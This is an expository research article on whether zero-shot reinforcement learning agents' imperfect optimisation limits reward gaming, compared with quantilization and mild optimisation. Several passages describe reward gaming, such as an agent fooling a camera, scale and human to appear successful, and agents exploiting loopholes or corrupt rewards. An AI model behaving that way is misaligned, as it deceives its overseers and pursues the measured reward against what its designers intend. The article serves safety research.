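# Whether the imperfect optimisation of zero-shot agents limits reward gaming

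## Zero-shot agents and the question about their imperfection

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to build agents that can take on any task in a given environment without practising it first. The agent learns how its environment behaves from recorded experience that contains no rewards. Someone later gives it a reward function, a rule that scores situations, and the agent immediately returns a way of behaving. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) tested eleven such methods. The best earned about four-fifths as much reward as a conventional agent trained on the same data with the rewards filled in.

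Reward functions often fail to capture what their designers meant, and an agent that optimises a faulty reward very hard can score well while doing something nobody wanted. Some AI safety researchers therefore study agents designed to optimise less hard. A zero-shot agent also falls short of the maximum, though not by design, which raises the question of whether its shortfall gives any of the same protection.

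### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, behaviour is divided into steps. At each step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action might be the force at each motor, and the reward might be the forward speed. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state.

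The agent aims for a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the standard definitions, which Jeen (2024) sets out in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. The sum of the discounted rewards is the *return*.

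The value function Q gives the return to expect from a particular choice. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. An agent that has the Q function of the best possible policy can act optimally without looking ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. In practice the agent only has an estimate of Q, usually from a neural network, and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

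An ordinary agent learns Q for one reward function, so it has to be trained again for each new task. Touati and colleagues point out that a trivial way to avoid this is to list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the best policy for each in advance. No one could do that at a useful scale. A workable method has to exploit what tasks in the same environment share, which is the environment's dynamics, that is, which states follow from which actions.

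### Why Q is linear in the reward

The object that captures the dynamics for this purpose is the *successor measure*. Fix a policy, a starting state s and a first action a. The successor measure M(s, a, X) is the expected discounted time that the policy will then spend in a region X of the state space:

M(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in X)

No reward appears in it. Suppose, as an invented example, that γ is 0.9, so that the discounted time adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps, and that a household robot with a certain policy will spend 6 of those steps in the hall, 3 in the kitchen and 1 at its charger. If the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, Q is 3. If it is 5 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, Q is 5. Add the two reward functions together and Q is 8. For any reward at all, Q is the time spent in each place multiplied by the reward there, summed over places:

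Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′), over all states s′

For a fixed policy, Q is linear in the reward, so doubling the reward doubles Q, and the Q of a sum of rewards is the sum of their Qs. Anyone who knows M can evaluate the policy on a new reward with a single weighted sum.

The restriction to a fixed policy matters because a new reward usually calls for a new policy, with a different M. Touati and Ollivier (2021) give an example in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* of an agent that should go to the nearer of two equally good targets. The optimal Q function for that task is not a linear combination of the optimal Q functions for each target alone. A zero-shot agent therefore needs successor measures for a family of policies, and a quick way to find the right one for each reward.

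### A forward-backward agent, step by step

Touati and Ollivier proposed the *forward-backward (FB) representation* to meet both needs. It consists of two learned functions. The forward function F takes a state, an action and a list of d numbers called the *task vector* z, and returns another list of d numbers. The backward function B takes a state and also returns a list of d numbers. Each task vector z has its own policy, which in every state s takes the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)·z, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

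In pretraining, the agent learns F and B from recorded transitions of the form "in state s, action a led to state s′". It trains F(s, a, z)·B(x), weighted by how common state x is in the data, to match the successor measure of the policy for z. In each update, roughly, the algorithm draws a transition from the data, an unrelated state x, and a random task vector z. It moves its estimate for reaching x from s towards γ times its estimate for reaching x from s′, given the action that the policy for z would take in s′. It also raises its estimate for reaching s′ from s, because that transition occurred in the data. It repeats this over many transitions and values of z, without using any reward.

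At test time someone supplies a reward function r, either as a formula or as a sample of states with their rewards (Touati and colleagues used 10,000 reward samples for most of their tasks). The agent goes through the states in its data, multiplies B(s) by the reward r(s), and takes the average:

z = average over the data of r(s) · B(s)

From then on, the agent follows the policy for that z, choosing in each state the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When actions are continuous, as with motor forces, there are too many to compare, so a second network learns to approximate the best one.

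A short derivation shows why this works. By linearity, Q is the successor measure times the reward, summed over states. Replacing the successor measure with its FB approximation turns the sum into F(s, a, z) multiplied by the average of r(s)B(s). That average is z, so F(s, a, z)·z is the Q function of the policy for z, on the reward r. The policy for z already takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z. A policy that always picks the best action according to its own Q function is optimal, so the agent has found the optimal policy for r without any search.

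The same arithmetic lets a user combine tasks after training. To send the agent to a target while keeping it away from forbidden places, Touati and Ollivier took B at the target and subtracted a multiple of B at each forbidden place. The resulting policies avoided those places in mazes, in a simulated robot arm task and in the video game *Ms. Pacman*.

Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact FB representation yields the optimal policy for every bounded reward. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed that exactness in a finite environment requires the dimension d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, and that with a smaller d the predicted optimal Q is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. They also found no guarantee that ordinary FB training converges, because the policy depends on F while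 F is being trained to represent the policy. The experiments of Touati and colleagues used d = 50 or 100 in continuous environments, where exactness would require infinitely many dimensions. Every FB agent in such an environment is therefore an approximation, and the theorem's guarantee holds only in the limit.

*Universal successor features* are an older variant of the same idea, in which the features are fixed beforehand. The designer chooses a list φ(s) of d features for each state, or learns them by a separate method. The agent then learns the expected discounted sum of these features under each policy, whereas an FB agent learns the expected time in each state. When the reward arrives, the agent uses linear regression to approximate it as a weighted sum of the features, and the weights become the task vector z. The policy is optimal for any reward that is exactly such a weighted sum,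 provided that the agent has learned the expected feature sums exactly. The choice of φ strongly affects which tasks the agent can solve. Touati and colleagues show that a sine and a cosine are enough to reach any position on a ring of n positions, but in their maze, an agent using its plain x and y coordinates as features could not solve goal-reaching tasks. An FB agent learns its features together with everything else, but at finite d it too is exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

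*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) classifies both methods as zero-shot in the strictest sense, because one computation on the reward selects a policy that the agent has already learned. The definition excludes fine-tuning and planning because they create behaviour that the pretrained representation does not yet contain.

### Two rewards and three returns

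All of this takes the reward function as given, but that function can differ from what its designer wants. The *intended reward* is the function that would express what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the function the agent receives. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for AI alignment, describe a system whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a human with a button provide signals of its success. The system could bring a sandwich, or it could hold a printed picture of one up to the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the human into pressing the button. A proxy reward based on those three signals gives both outcomes the same score.

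Taylor et al. take their general explanation of such failures from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and the designer may care about one of those variables. Jeen notes that conventional reinforcement learning agents exploit weaknesses in their training environments to collect high rewards.

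*Reward gaming* here means behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in the real environment but a low intended reward. A zero-shot agent can also fail in a way that looks similar from outside, by choosing behaviour whose value it has overestimated. This *model-error failure* earns less proxy reward than the agent predicted. Comparing three returns distinguishes the two cases: the proxy return the agent predicts (for an FB agent, F(s, a, z)·z at the start), the proxy return it collects when it acts, and the return the same behaviour would earn under the intended reward.

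| | Predicted proxy return | Realised proxy return | Realised intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | High | High | High |
| Reward gaming | High | High | Low |
| Model-error failure | High | Low | Usually low |

The agent's prediction is high in every row, so it cannot serve as a warning. The realised proxy return can reveal model error but cannot distinguish success from gaming. Only someone who can judge the intended outcome can tell those two apart. In the sandwich example, the picture and the rock would be gaming. It would be model error if the agent predicted that some untried movement would produce a sandwich, made the movement and produced nothing.

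Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, recorded a clear example of the bottom row. They trained FB agents for a maze on datasets of different size and quality, then compared the predicted Q values with the returns the agents earned. As the datasets got smaller and worse, the predicted values rose while the actual returns stayed low.

The shortfall instead compares the realised proxy return with the best proxy return that any policy could achieve, and it gives no direct information about the third column. The standard tests cannot fill in that column either, because researchers score a zero-shot agent with the same reward function that they gave it, so the proxy and intended rewards coincide and gaming cannot show up. The four-fifths figure from Touati and colleagues measures only realised proxy return.

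### Accidental mildness or misdirected pressure

*Mild optimisation* means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited strength, so that extreme solutions are unlikely. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. If it optimises mildly, it paints the car and stops, without looking for tiny improvements to its score.

The Alignment Forum's *Mild Optimization* page presents the idea as a remedy for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its worth once someone optimises for it. The best-known formal version is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of options and so bounds the expected harm. The agenda by Taylor et al., which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016), remarks that many AI systems are already mild optimisers simply because they lack the resources and capability to be anything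 else, which bears directly on zero-shot agents.

One hypothesis applies that remark to the shortfall, and holds that a zero-shot agent that earns 80% of the achievable proxy return has stopped short of the region where the proxy diverges from what was intended. Gaming a reward often takes precision. Taylor et al. imagine test environments in the style of an Atari game whose glitches can be exploited only through a particularly clever sequence of actions, and an agent with a coarse picture of its environment may never find such a sequence. FB agents do have a coarse picture. Touati and Ollivier expect their method to keep the long-range layout of a reward and blur its local details, and a loophole may well be a local detail. Stopping short also has a precedent in neural network training, which engineers often halt early because a network that fits its training data less perfectly can do better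 on new data. Taylor et al. count this as an improvised form of mild optimisation.

The rival hypothesis is that the agent optimises fully, but for a different quantity from the proxy reward. It always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. Compressing a reward function into d numbers discards part of it (Touati and Ollivier state that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero), and the agent optimises what remains, the *projected reward*. The discarded part might be a loophole, but it might equally be the penalty that kept the agent away from something harmful. Russell's warning would then apply more strongly, since the projected reward depends on fewer features of the situation than the proxy did. This is an inference, as Russell was not writing about task vectors. F also contains errors, and an agent that always takes the highest estimate will tend to take actions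 whose estimates are too high. Under this hypothesis, the agent loses proxy reward because its optimisation is misdirected, so the loss is not evidence that it optimises less.

The two possibilities lead to different predictions. If the shortfall acts as mild optimisation, agents with a larger shortfall should game a faulty reward less often, and their intended return should fall less than a stronger optimiser's on the same reward. If the shortfall only redirects the optimisation pressure, a larger one should bring neither benefit, and the intended return may fall along with the proxy return or even faster. Any protection from the shortfall would also be temporary because, as Taylor et al. warn, relying on a lack of capability becomes harder as systems improve.

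No published experiment appears to have given a zero-shot agent a deliberately faulty reward and recorded all three returns, so the evidence has to come from results about parts of the question. More than one hypothesis could be partly right. Di Ventura and colleagues trace the error of zero-shot methods to selecting the policy, encoding the reward, and learning from limited data. An error from one of these sources could restrain the agent while an error from another misdirects it.

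## Where the lost reward goes and how much is lost

A zero-shot agent would be a weaker optimiser if its search over policies were incomplete. An agent that has lost part of the reward, or is wrong about where its policies lead, still searches just as hard, but with faulty information. The size of the reward shortfall is therefore little evidence of how mildly the agent optimises unless we also know its cause.

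### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues place an upper limit on the loss, with one term for each source of error:

largest value of Q\*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ C₁ · inference error + C₂ · reward error + C₃ · approximation error

Q\* is the value under the best possible policy for the given reward, and Q^π is the value under the policy the agent actually follows. The left-hand side is how far Q^π falls short of Q\* at the worst starting point. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on things like the discount factor and the size of the reward.

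*Inference error* arises when the agent cannot fully work out the best policy from its learned representation and a reward. The clearest case is an early method that stores successor features for a fixed set of policies. Given a new reward, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the highest-scoring one. The resulting policy is at least as good as each stored policy, but it may be far from optimal if the agent never trained on anything like the new reward. The error grows with the distance between the new task vector and the nearest one in the stored set.

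*Reward error* is the part of the reward that the agent's encoding loses. With successor features, it is the largest gap between the reward and the weighted sum of features that approximates it, and the bound multiplies that gap by 2/(1 − γ). A gap of g can change any policy's return by at most g/(1 − γ). The bound is twice this because the agent may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own by that amount. At γ = 0.95, a gap of 0.1 could reduce the return by up to 4, where a reward of 1 at every step would total 20.

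*Approximation error* is the difference between the representation the agent learned and the correct one. It results from limited data, network capacity and training, and it can persist even in very small problems. Zheng and colleagues trained an FB agent for 100,000 steps in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers exactly. The agent's errors levelled off without reaching zero, and its policies still differed measurably from the optimal ones.

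The methods differ in which errors they can make:

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with a stored set of policies | Yes, if no stored policy suits the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Universal successor features | None | Yes | Yes |
| Forward-backward (FB) representation | Yes, if F and B cannot reproduce the successor measures | None, by definition | Yes |
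| Direct methods | None | Yes, if the encoding cannot express the reward | Yes, and more with heavier compression |

Direct methods skip successor measures and train a network to output the optimal Q for an encoded reward. Different rewards can receive the same encoding, in which case the network outputs the same Q for all of them.

FB's task vector does lose part of the reward, but Di Ventura and colleagues count that loss as inference error because FB does not assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They acknowledge that the two kinds of error are closely related. The agent still takes the highest-valued action in every state, so FB's inference error, despite the name, does not mean that the agent left some policies unexamined.

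### Trading one error for another in Four Rooms

Di Ventura and colleagues measured the three errors in Four Rooms, a simulated grid of connected rooms in which an agent moves one cell at a time. It has 104 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and no randomness. The environment is small enough that they could compute the optimal policies and successor measures exactly, so every error came from the agent's representation. The test rewards were highest at a goal cell and decreased with distance from it.

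The successor-feature methods used one feature for each square block of the floor, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. Blocks of four by four cells gave 9 features, and single-cell blocks gave 104. With the larger blocks, fitting the reward replaces it with its average over each block. An agent that optimises this averaged reward perfectly will head for the right block but still lose return, because it has no reason to prefer the goal cell to any other cell in the block.

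As the blocks became finer, this reward error shrank, and it vanished once every cell had its own feature. Other errors grew, however. An agent with universal successor features had to learn how a longer list of numbers varies from task to task, and its approximation error rose. FB's approximation error also rose as its representation grew, while its inference error, the largest part of its total, fell. The method with stored policies had the smallest approximation error because it learned each policy separately, but its inference error rose as the same few policies had to cover a larger space of tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch": the methods made different kinds of errors, but their total errors were comparable in size.

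The loss caused by an unfamiliar reward is classed as a different type of error depending on the method. In a further test, the researchers kept the number of training tasks at four and sorted the runs by how far the test task was from the nearest training task. The effect of this distance showed up as inference error for the method with stored policies, and as approximation error for universal successor features and FB.

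Four Rooms is very different from a simulated robot, and its agents used simple fitted formulas instead of neural networks, so the relative sizes of the errors may not carry over. But the study shows that two agents can have similar shortfalls for different reasons. A 20% shortfall, for example, could come mostly from an incomplete set of policies in one agent and mostly from a distorted reward in another. The study also shows that changing the size of the representation can reduce one source of error while increasing another.

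### A guarantee, and rewards with arbitrarily large errors

For FB agents, Touati and Ollivier give a more specific limit:

shortfall ≤ 3 · ε · max|r| / (1 − γ)

ε measures how far F and B are from the true successor measure of the policy the agent follows. It is the error in the predicted number of discounted steps at each place, added up over all places. The household robot, for example, spent 6 discounted steps in the hall, 3 in the kitchen and 1 at its charger. If it had predicted 5, 3 and 2, it would have been wrong by 1 step in the hall and 1 at the charger, so ε would be 2. The guarantee requires ε to hold for every starting state and first action.

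The limit follows from the linearity of Q. Each misplaced step can be worth at most max|r|, the largest absolute reward, so the agent's prediction of its own return is off by at most ε · max|r|. An error of that size can lead it to prefer a slightly worse action. Since it can make this mistake at every step, the losses accumulate over the horizon, which introduces the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only when 3ε is less than 1, meaning the agent misplaces less than a third of a step in total. That is a third of a step out of 10 at γ = 0.9, and out of 100 at γ = 0.99, a common choice for simulated robots. An agent with larger errors may still do well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

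Zheng and colleagues proved that errors in predicted value can be arbitrarily large when d is too small, which seems at first to contradict even this weak guarantee. Their proof relies on the fact that, with too few dimensions, there is always some non-zero reward for which the average of r(s)B(s) is exactly zero. The task vector is then zero as well, so the agent predicts a value of zero for every action. If the best policy can earn something on that reward, the prediction is wrong, and scaling up the reward makes the error larger.

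In the household example, suppose d is 1, B has the same value in the kitchen and at the charger, and the two places are equally common in the data. Let the reward be +1 in the kitchen, −1 at the charger and 0 in the hall. The kitchen and charger terms cancel, so z is 0. A robot that starts in the kitchen could get a return of 10 by staying there, but the agent predicts a return of 0 for every action. With rewards of +1,000 and −1,000, the best return is 10,000 and the prediction is still 0.

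The two results are compatible because the error that the guarantee permits is also proportional to the largest reward. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies both the actual error and the permitted error by 1,000. The agent's behaviour does not change, and the loss is the same fraction of the best return. Zheng and colleagues show that no fixed limit on the error can hold for rewards of every size, but Touati and Ollivier never claimed such a limit.

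In the example, ε is too large for the guarantee to rule out the loss, because F and B cannot tell the kitchen from the charger and so the agent predicts that it will spend equal time in both whatever it does. If ε is tiny, the guarantee implies that a reward invisible to B cannot be worth much to any policy, relative to the reward's size. A reward that switches between positive and negative over very short distances might be like this, if the agent moves too fast to stay on the positive spots. Losing such rewards is harmless, but an agent with a larger ε may also be losing rewards that matter.

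The arbitrary error is in the predicted value, while the shortfall is in the return the agent actually earns. When z is zero, all actions tie and the agent picks among them by some arbitrary rule, so it might stay in the kitchen by luck. Zheng and colleagues therefore conclude only that the policy may not be optimal.

Neither result could serve as the safety guarantee that mild optimisation needs. The bounds by Di Ventura and colleagues and by Touati and Ollivier limit how much proxy return the agent can lose. A safety guarantee would have to set a minimum loss, to stop the agent from doing too well on a faulty proxy. The theory allows an agent with a large ε to find the best policy for a particular proxy reward, including one with a loophole.

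### Measured shortfalls

The four-fifths figure from Touati and colleagues is relative to a conventional agent trained on the same data. That agent is also imperfect, so the comparison probably understates the true shortfall.

The more recent results vary a great deal and come from different groups with different implementations. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) tests seven ways of learning a representation on three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called Cheetah and a four-legged robot. The reference, called an oracle, is a conventional agent trained on the true rewards. The paper's improved training procedure raised zero-shot scores by an average of 20% and brought them closer to the oracle's.

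Zheng and colleagues tested seven zero-shot methods on the same three types of robot, among others. Earlier publications had reported inconsistent scores on these benchmarks, so they reimplemented every method and used the same settings wherever possible. Their comparison includes TD-JEPA, a recent method that learns both its features and their expected future sums with a single training objective. The table gives average scores over four tasks per robot, out of a maximum of 1,000.

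| Robot | FB (Zheng and colleagues) | TD-JEPA (Zheng and colleagues) | Best of seven methods (Zheng and colleagues) | Standard training (Bendib and colleagues) | Improved training (Bendib and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 316 | 619 | 560 | 611 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 185 | 378 | 464 | 579 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 461 | 645 | 634 | 704 |

The two groups trained their agents differently, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Zheng and colleagues did not include an agent trained on the rewards, but their scores still put a lower limit on the shortfall, because the best achievable return on a task must be at least as high as the return any tested agent earned. Their FB agent fell short by at least 35% on the walker, 28% on the cheetah and 62% on the quadruped. The quadruped shortfall is much larger than the one-fifth that the older comparison suggested.

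The newer method, TD-JEPA, did not reliably reduce the loss. It scored higher than FB on the quadruped but lower on the other two robots. On a separate set of tasks, in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target, FB scored 2 and another zero-shot method, HILP, scored 30. HILP learns to estimate how long it takes to get from one state to another, which suits such goals. The shortfall depends on the method, the robot, the task and the details of the implementation. Relying on the shortfall for safety would require knowing its size for a new reward in advance, and that can't be predicted from these benchmarks.

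### How developers reduce the shortfall

The most obvious remedy is a larger representation. Touati and Ollivier recommend increasing its dimension, d, when the agent has to handle many kinds of reward, because the task vector then preserves more of each one. In Four Rooms, a larger d reduced the loss of reward information but made the rest of the representation harder to learn.

Bendib and colleagues found that the second effect can dominate. They trained agents with d between 50 and 1,000. Under the standard procedure, scores often fell rapidly once d exceeded 100, and on the walker and Cheetah the agents failed almost completely at 750 and 1,000. The cause is how most methods choose practice tasks. During pretraining, they pick task vectors at random from all possible directions, and the agent learns a policy for each. But a robot can only behave in a limited range of ways, so as d grows,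 a random task vector becomes less likely to distinguish one achievable behaviour from another.

They express this as a formula for how much the return varies between policies on a random task:

average variance of return = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

Each λ measures how much the robot's possible behaviours differ along one direction in the feature space. If they differ along only a few directions, the sum of the λs hardly grows with d, and the average variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/d. Increasing d from 50 to 1,000 would cut it to about a twentieth. The same policy is still best for each task, but its advantage over the others becomes so small that noise in training can hide it.

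To solve this, they draw the practice tasks from the data. They take thousands of short stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each one, and use the sum as a task vector that rewards that type of behaviour. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and sample new practice tasks from it. Agents trained this way kept relatively stable scores up to 1,000 dimensions. But when they used complete trajectories instead of short stretches, scores on the walker and the quadruped fell below those of agents trained on random tasks, apparently because long recordings mixed useful movements with failures.

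Bendib and colleagues note that behaviour which is possible but rare in the data may be under-represented in the practice tasks. An agent trained on these tasks should therefore improve mainly on rewards that call for behaviour common in the data. Whether this makes reward gaming more or less likely depends on whether the loophole requires unusual behaviour, which the average scores do not show.

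Designers can also save capacity by deciding in advance what rewards will depend on. Touati and Ollivier trained B for *Ms. Pacman* on the player's position alone, while F still received the full state. All d dimensions could then be used to represent rewards that depend on position, and the same theoretical guarantees held for those rewards. However, the agent cannot represent a reward that depends on anything else, such as a penalty for being near a ghost wherever the ghost is.

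The remaining methods work after the reward arrives. The formula for an FB agent's task vector z is guaranteed to give the best one only if F and B are exact. If they contain errors, another z may select a policy that gets a higher return. A developer can look for it by trying several values of z in the environment, measuring the proxy return of each and moving towards the better ones. This search adjusts only the d numbers in z and leaves the neural networks unchanged.

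A related method, the proto successor measure, runs such a search as a standard step. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, the agent represents each policy by a list of weights. Given a reward, it looks for the weights with the highest expected return, without letting any predicted visiting time be negative. They consider this a borderline case of zero-shot learning because, although the search creates no new policies, it takes longer when the representation contains more of them.

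A search over z can correct a poor choice among the agent's existing policies, but it cannot produce a policy that no task vector represents. Touati and Ollivier suggest adding a correction to the agent's Q function if necessary. The correction starts at zero and is learned from actual rewards. It removes the restriction to existing policies, but the agent is then no longer strictly zero-shot.

Both steps matter for reward gaming because they reintroduce the original proxy reward. A search that measures proxy return in the environment uses the uncompressed reward, including its loopholes. A few rounds of search could lead the agent to a loophole that a coarse task vector had kept it away from. This follows from the search selecting for high proxy return, but no one appears to have tested it.

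Developers thus treat the shortfall as a defect and have several ways to reduce it. None of the methods has a setting that would keep the shortfall at a chosen level. Lowering the dimension d would not reliably weaken the agent. A smaller d makes the representation coarser, but in experiments by Bendib and colleagues, raising d lowered the scores under one training procedure and left them fairly stable under another. Changing d also alters which parts of the reward the agent can perceive, so a designer who lowered it to weaken the agent would also change the agent's goal.

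## What makes quantilization safe, and why a low score is not enough

Quantilization's safety guarantee comes from limiting how far an agent's choices can depart from choices its designers already trust. Limiting how much proxy return the agent can lose does not make it safe. A quantilizer takes a *base distribution*, which gives each available option a probability, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the options by expected proxy return, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and randomly picks one of the options it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

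MIRI, where Jessica Taylor developed quantilization, suggests using the actions a human might take as the base, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. The options can also be whole policies, which makes quantilization easier to compare with a zero-shot agent, because such an agent responds to a reward with a policy.

### The bound and its proof

Let p(x) be the base probability of policy x, and c(x) the harm it would do that the proxy reward leaves out. The policies that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q. Their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each one by q:

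new probability of x = p(x) / q if x is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A factor of this kind, comparing an agent's probabilities with those of the base, is a *density ratio*. Multiplying each policy's probability by its harm and adding up the results gives the bound:

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(x) / q) · c(x) = (expected harm of the base) / q

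The proof does not require knowing which policies are harmful. This makes it useful against reward gaming, because designers who knew the loopholes could fix the reward.

Suppose the base contains 10,000 equally likely policies. One of them games the reward and does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none. A policy drawn from the base then has an expected harm of 1,000/10,000 = 0.1. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The gaming policy has the highest proxy return, so it is one of the 100 policies the quantilizer keeps. The quantilizer selects it with probability 1/100, so the expected harm is exactly 10. A maximiser always selects it and does 1,000 units of harm.

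The table also includes invented proxy returns, in the same units as the harm. The last column is the proxy return minus the largest possible expected harm.

| Method of selection | Average proxy return | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base (q = 1) | 25 | 0.1 | 24.9 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 35 | 1 | 34 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 38.1 | 10 | 28.1 |
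| Maximise | 48 | 1,000 | −952 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy return by 3.1 but also raises the possible harm by 9. The best value of q depends on how steeply the proxy return rises towards the top of the base distribution. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that imitating the base is best if all the policies score about the same, because selection then adds risk and gains almost nothing.

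Designers can also choose q based on the risk they are willing to accept. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calculates q by dividing the base's expected error by the acceptable level. With an expected error of 0.1 and an acceptable level of 2, q would be 0.05. The paper also cautions that it is tempting to lower q, since doing so seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

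Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee earns a higher expected proxy return. Suppose a method makes some policy more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. If that policy causes all the harm, the expected harm exceeds the bound. A method that is safe whichever policies cause the harm must therefore respect the limit for every policy. A quantilizer earns the most within that limit because it gives the best policies as much probability as the limit allows. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of keeping an agent close to a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers can specify a safe policy but know nothing about the possible harm except that it is never negative.

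This guarantee requires random choice. An agent that always returns the same policy gives it a probability of 1, so a policy with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes 10,000 times as likely. *when to use quantilization* makes the same point about agents that maximise a mixture of reward and similarity to the base, because they also tend to settle on a single choice. An FB agent returns one fixed policy for each reward, so its density ratio over whole policies can be enormous even when it earns little reward, although its ratio over the states it visits may be much smaller.

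### What the bound assumes

The bound is useful only if the base distribution has low expected harm. If the base harm in the example were 10 instead of 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause expected harm of 1,000, as much as the maximiser. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization with picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Picking without inspecting the apples is reasonable only if we know that rotten ones are rare. The overview leaves open where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to estimate its average error.

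A distribution over policies can be a poor base for quantilization even when few situations are dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies environments in which some states are corrupt, meaning that the observed reward there is false. Its simplest quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average true reward per step is within about 0.06 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that states with a high true reward are common.

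Sampling from the highest-scoring policies does not give the same protection. Many of these policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes, so a policy sampled from among them would still end up there. Everitt and colleagues fixed this by requiring the candidate policies to earn their rewards in separate sets of states. They consider this version impractical because it has to evaluate every policy.

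The bound also requires that harm is never negative, because otherwise hidden benefits could cancel hidden harms in the average. Suppose half the base policies have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. Their average harm is zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks a harmful policy. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

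*When to use quantilization* concludes that only imitating the base gives any guarantee when hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) draws a similar distinction. With adequate demonstrations as the base, quantilization has the better guarantee if the proxy overestimates performance, but not if it underestimates it.

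Finally, the quantilizer has to choose once, for the whole course of behaviour. Suppose a household robot is at a medicine cabinet with a four-digit code, and the proxy favours opening it. The base distribution presses digits at random and opens the cabinet once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer that chooses the whole sequence with q = 0.1 opens it at most once in 1,000 attempts. One that quantilizes each press with q = 0.1 picks the best of the ten digits each time, so it always enters the right code. This makes each correct press only 10 times as likely, but over four presses the factors multiply to 10,000.

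Over T steps, the density ratio can reach (1/q)ᵀ. To keep it below 10 for four presses, the robot would have to sample each digit from the top 56% of the base. For 1,000 steps, it would have to sample from the top 99.8% at every step, which is almost pure imitation. The original bound still holds if each step's harm depends only on that step's action, but in the cabinet example the harm depends on the combination of digits. Zero-shot agents choose their actions state by state, so a small preference at each step can lead to behaviour that the base would almost never produce.

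### Near-optimal agents can still game

A quantilizer falls short of the optimal proxy return because it limits its density ratio, but an agent can fall short without limiting that ratio. Suppose every policy either does what the designer intended or games the reward. The best intended policy earns a proxy return of 40, and the best gaming policy earns 48. An agent within 5 of the optimum earns at least 43, so it must be gaming. An agent within 20 of the optimum earns at least 28, so it could be doing either.

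Increasing the allowed shortfall never excludes gaming, because the gaming policy that earns 48 is optimal and so is always allowed. A near-optimality guarantee could exclude gaming only if the best honest policy outscored every gaming policy by more than the allowed shortfall. In that case a perfect maximiser would also be honest, so safety would not depend on using a weak agent.

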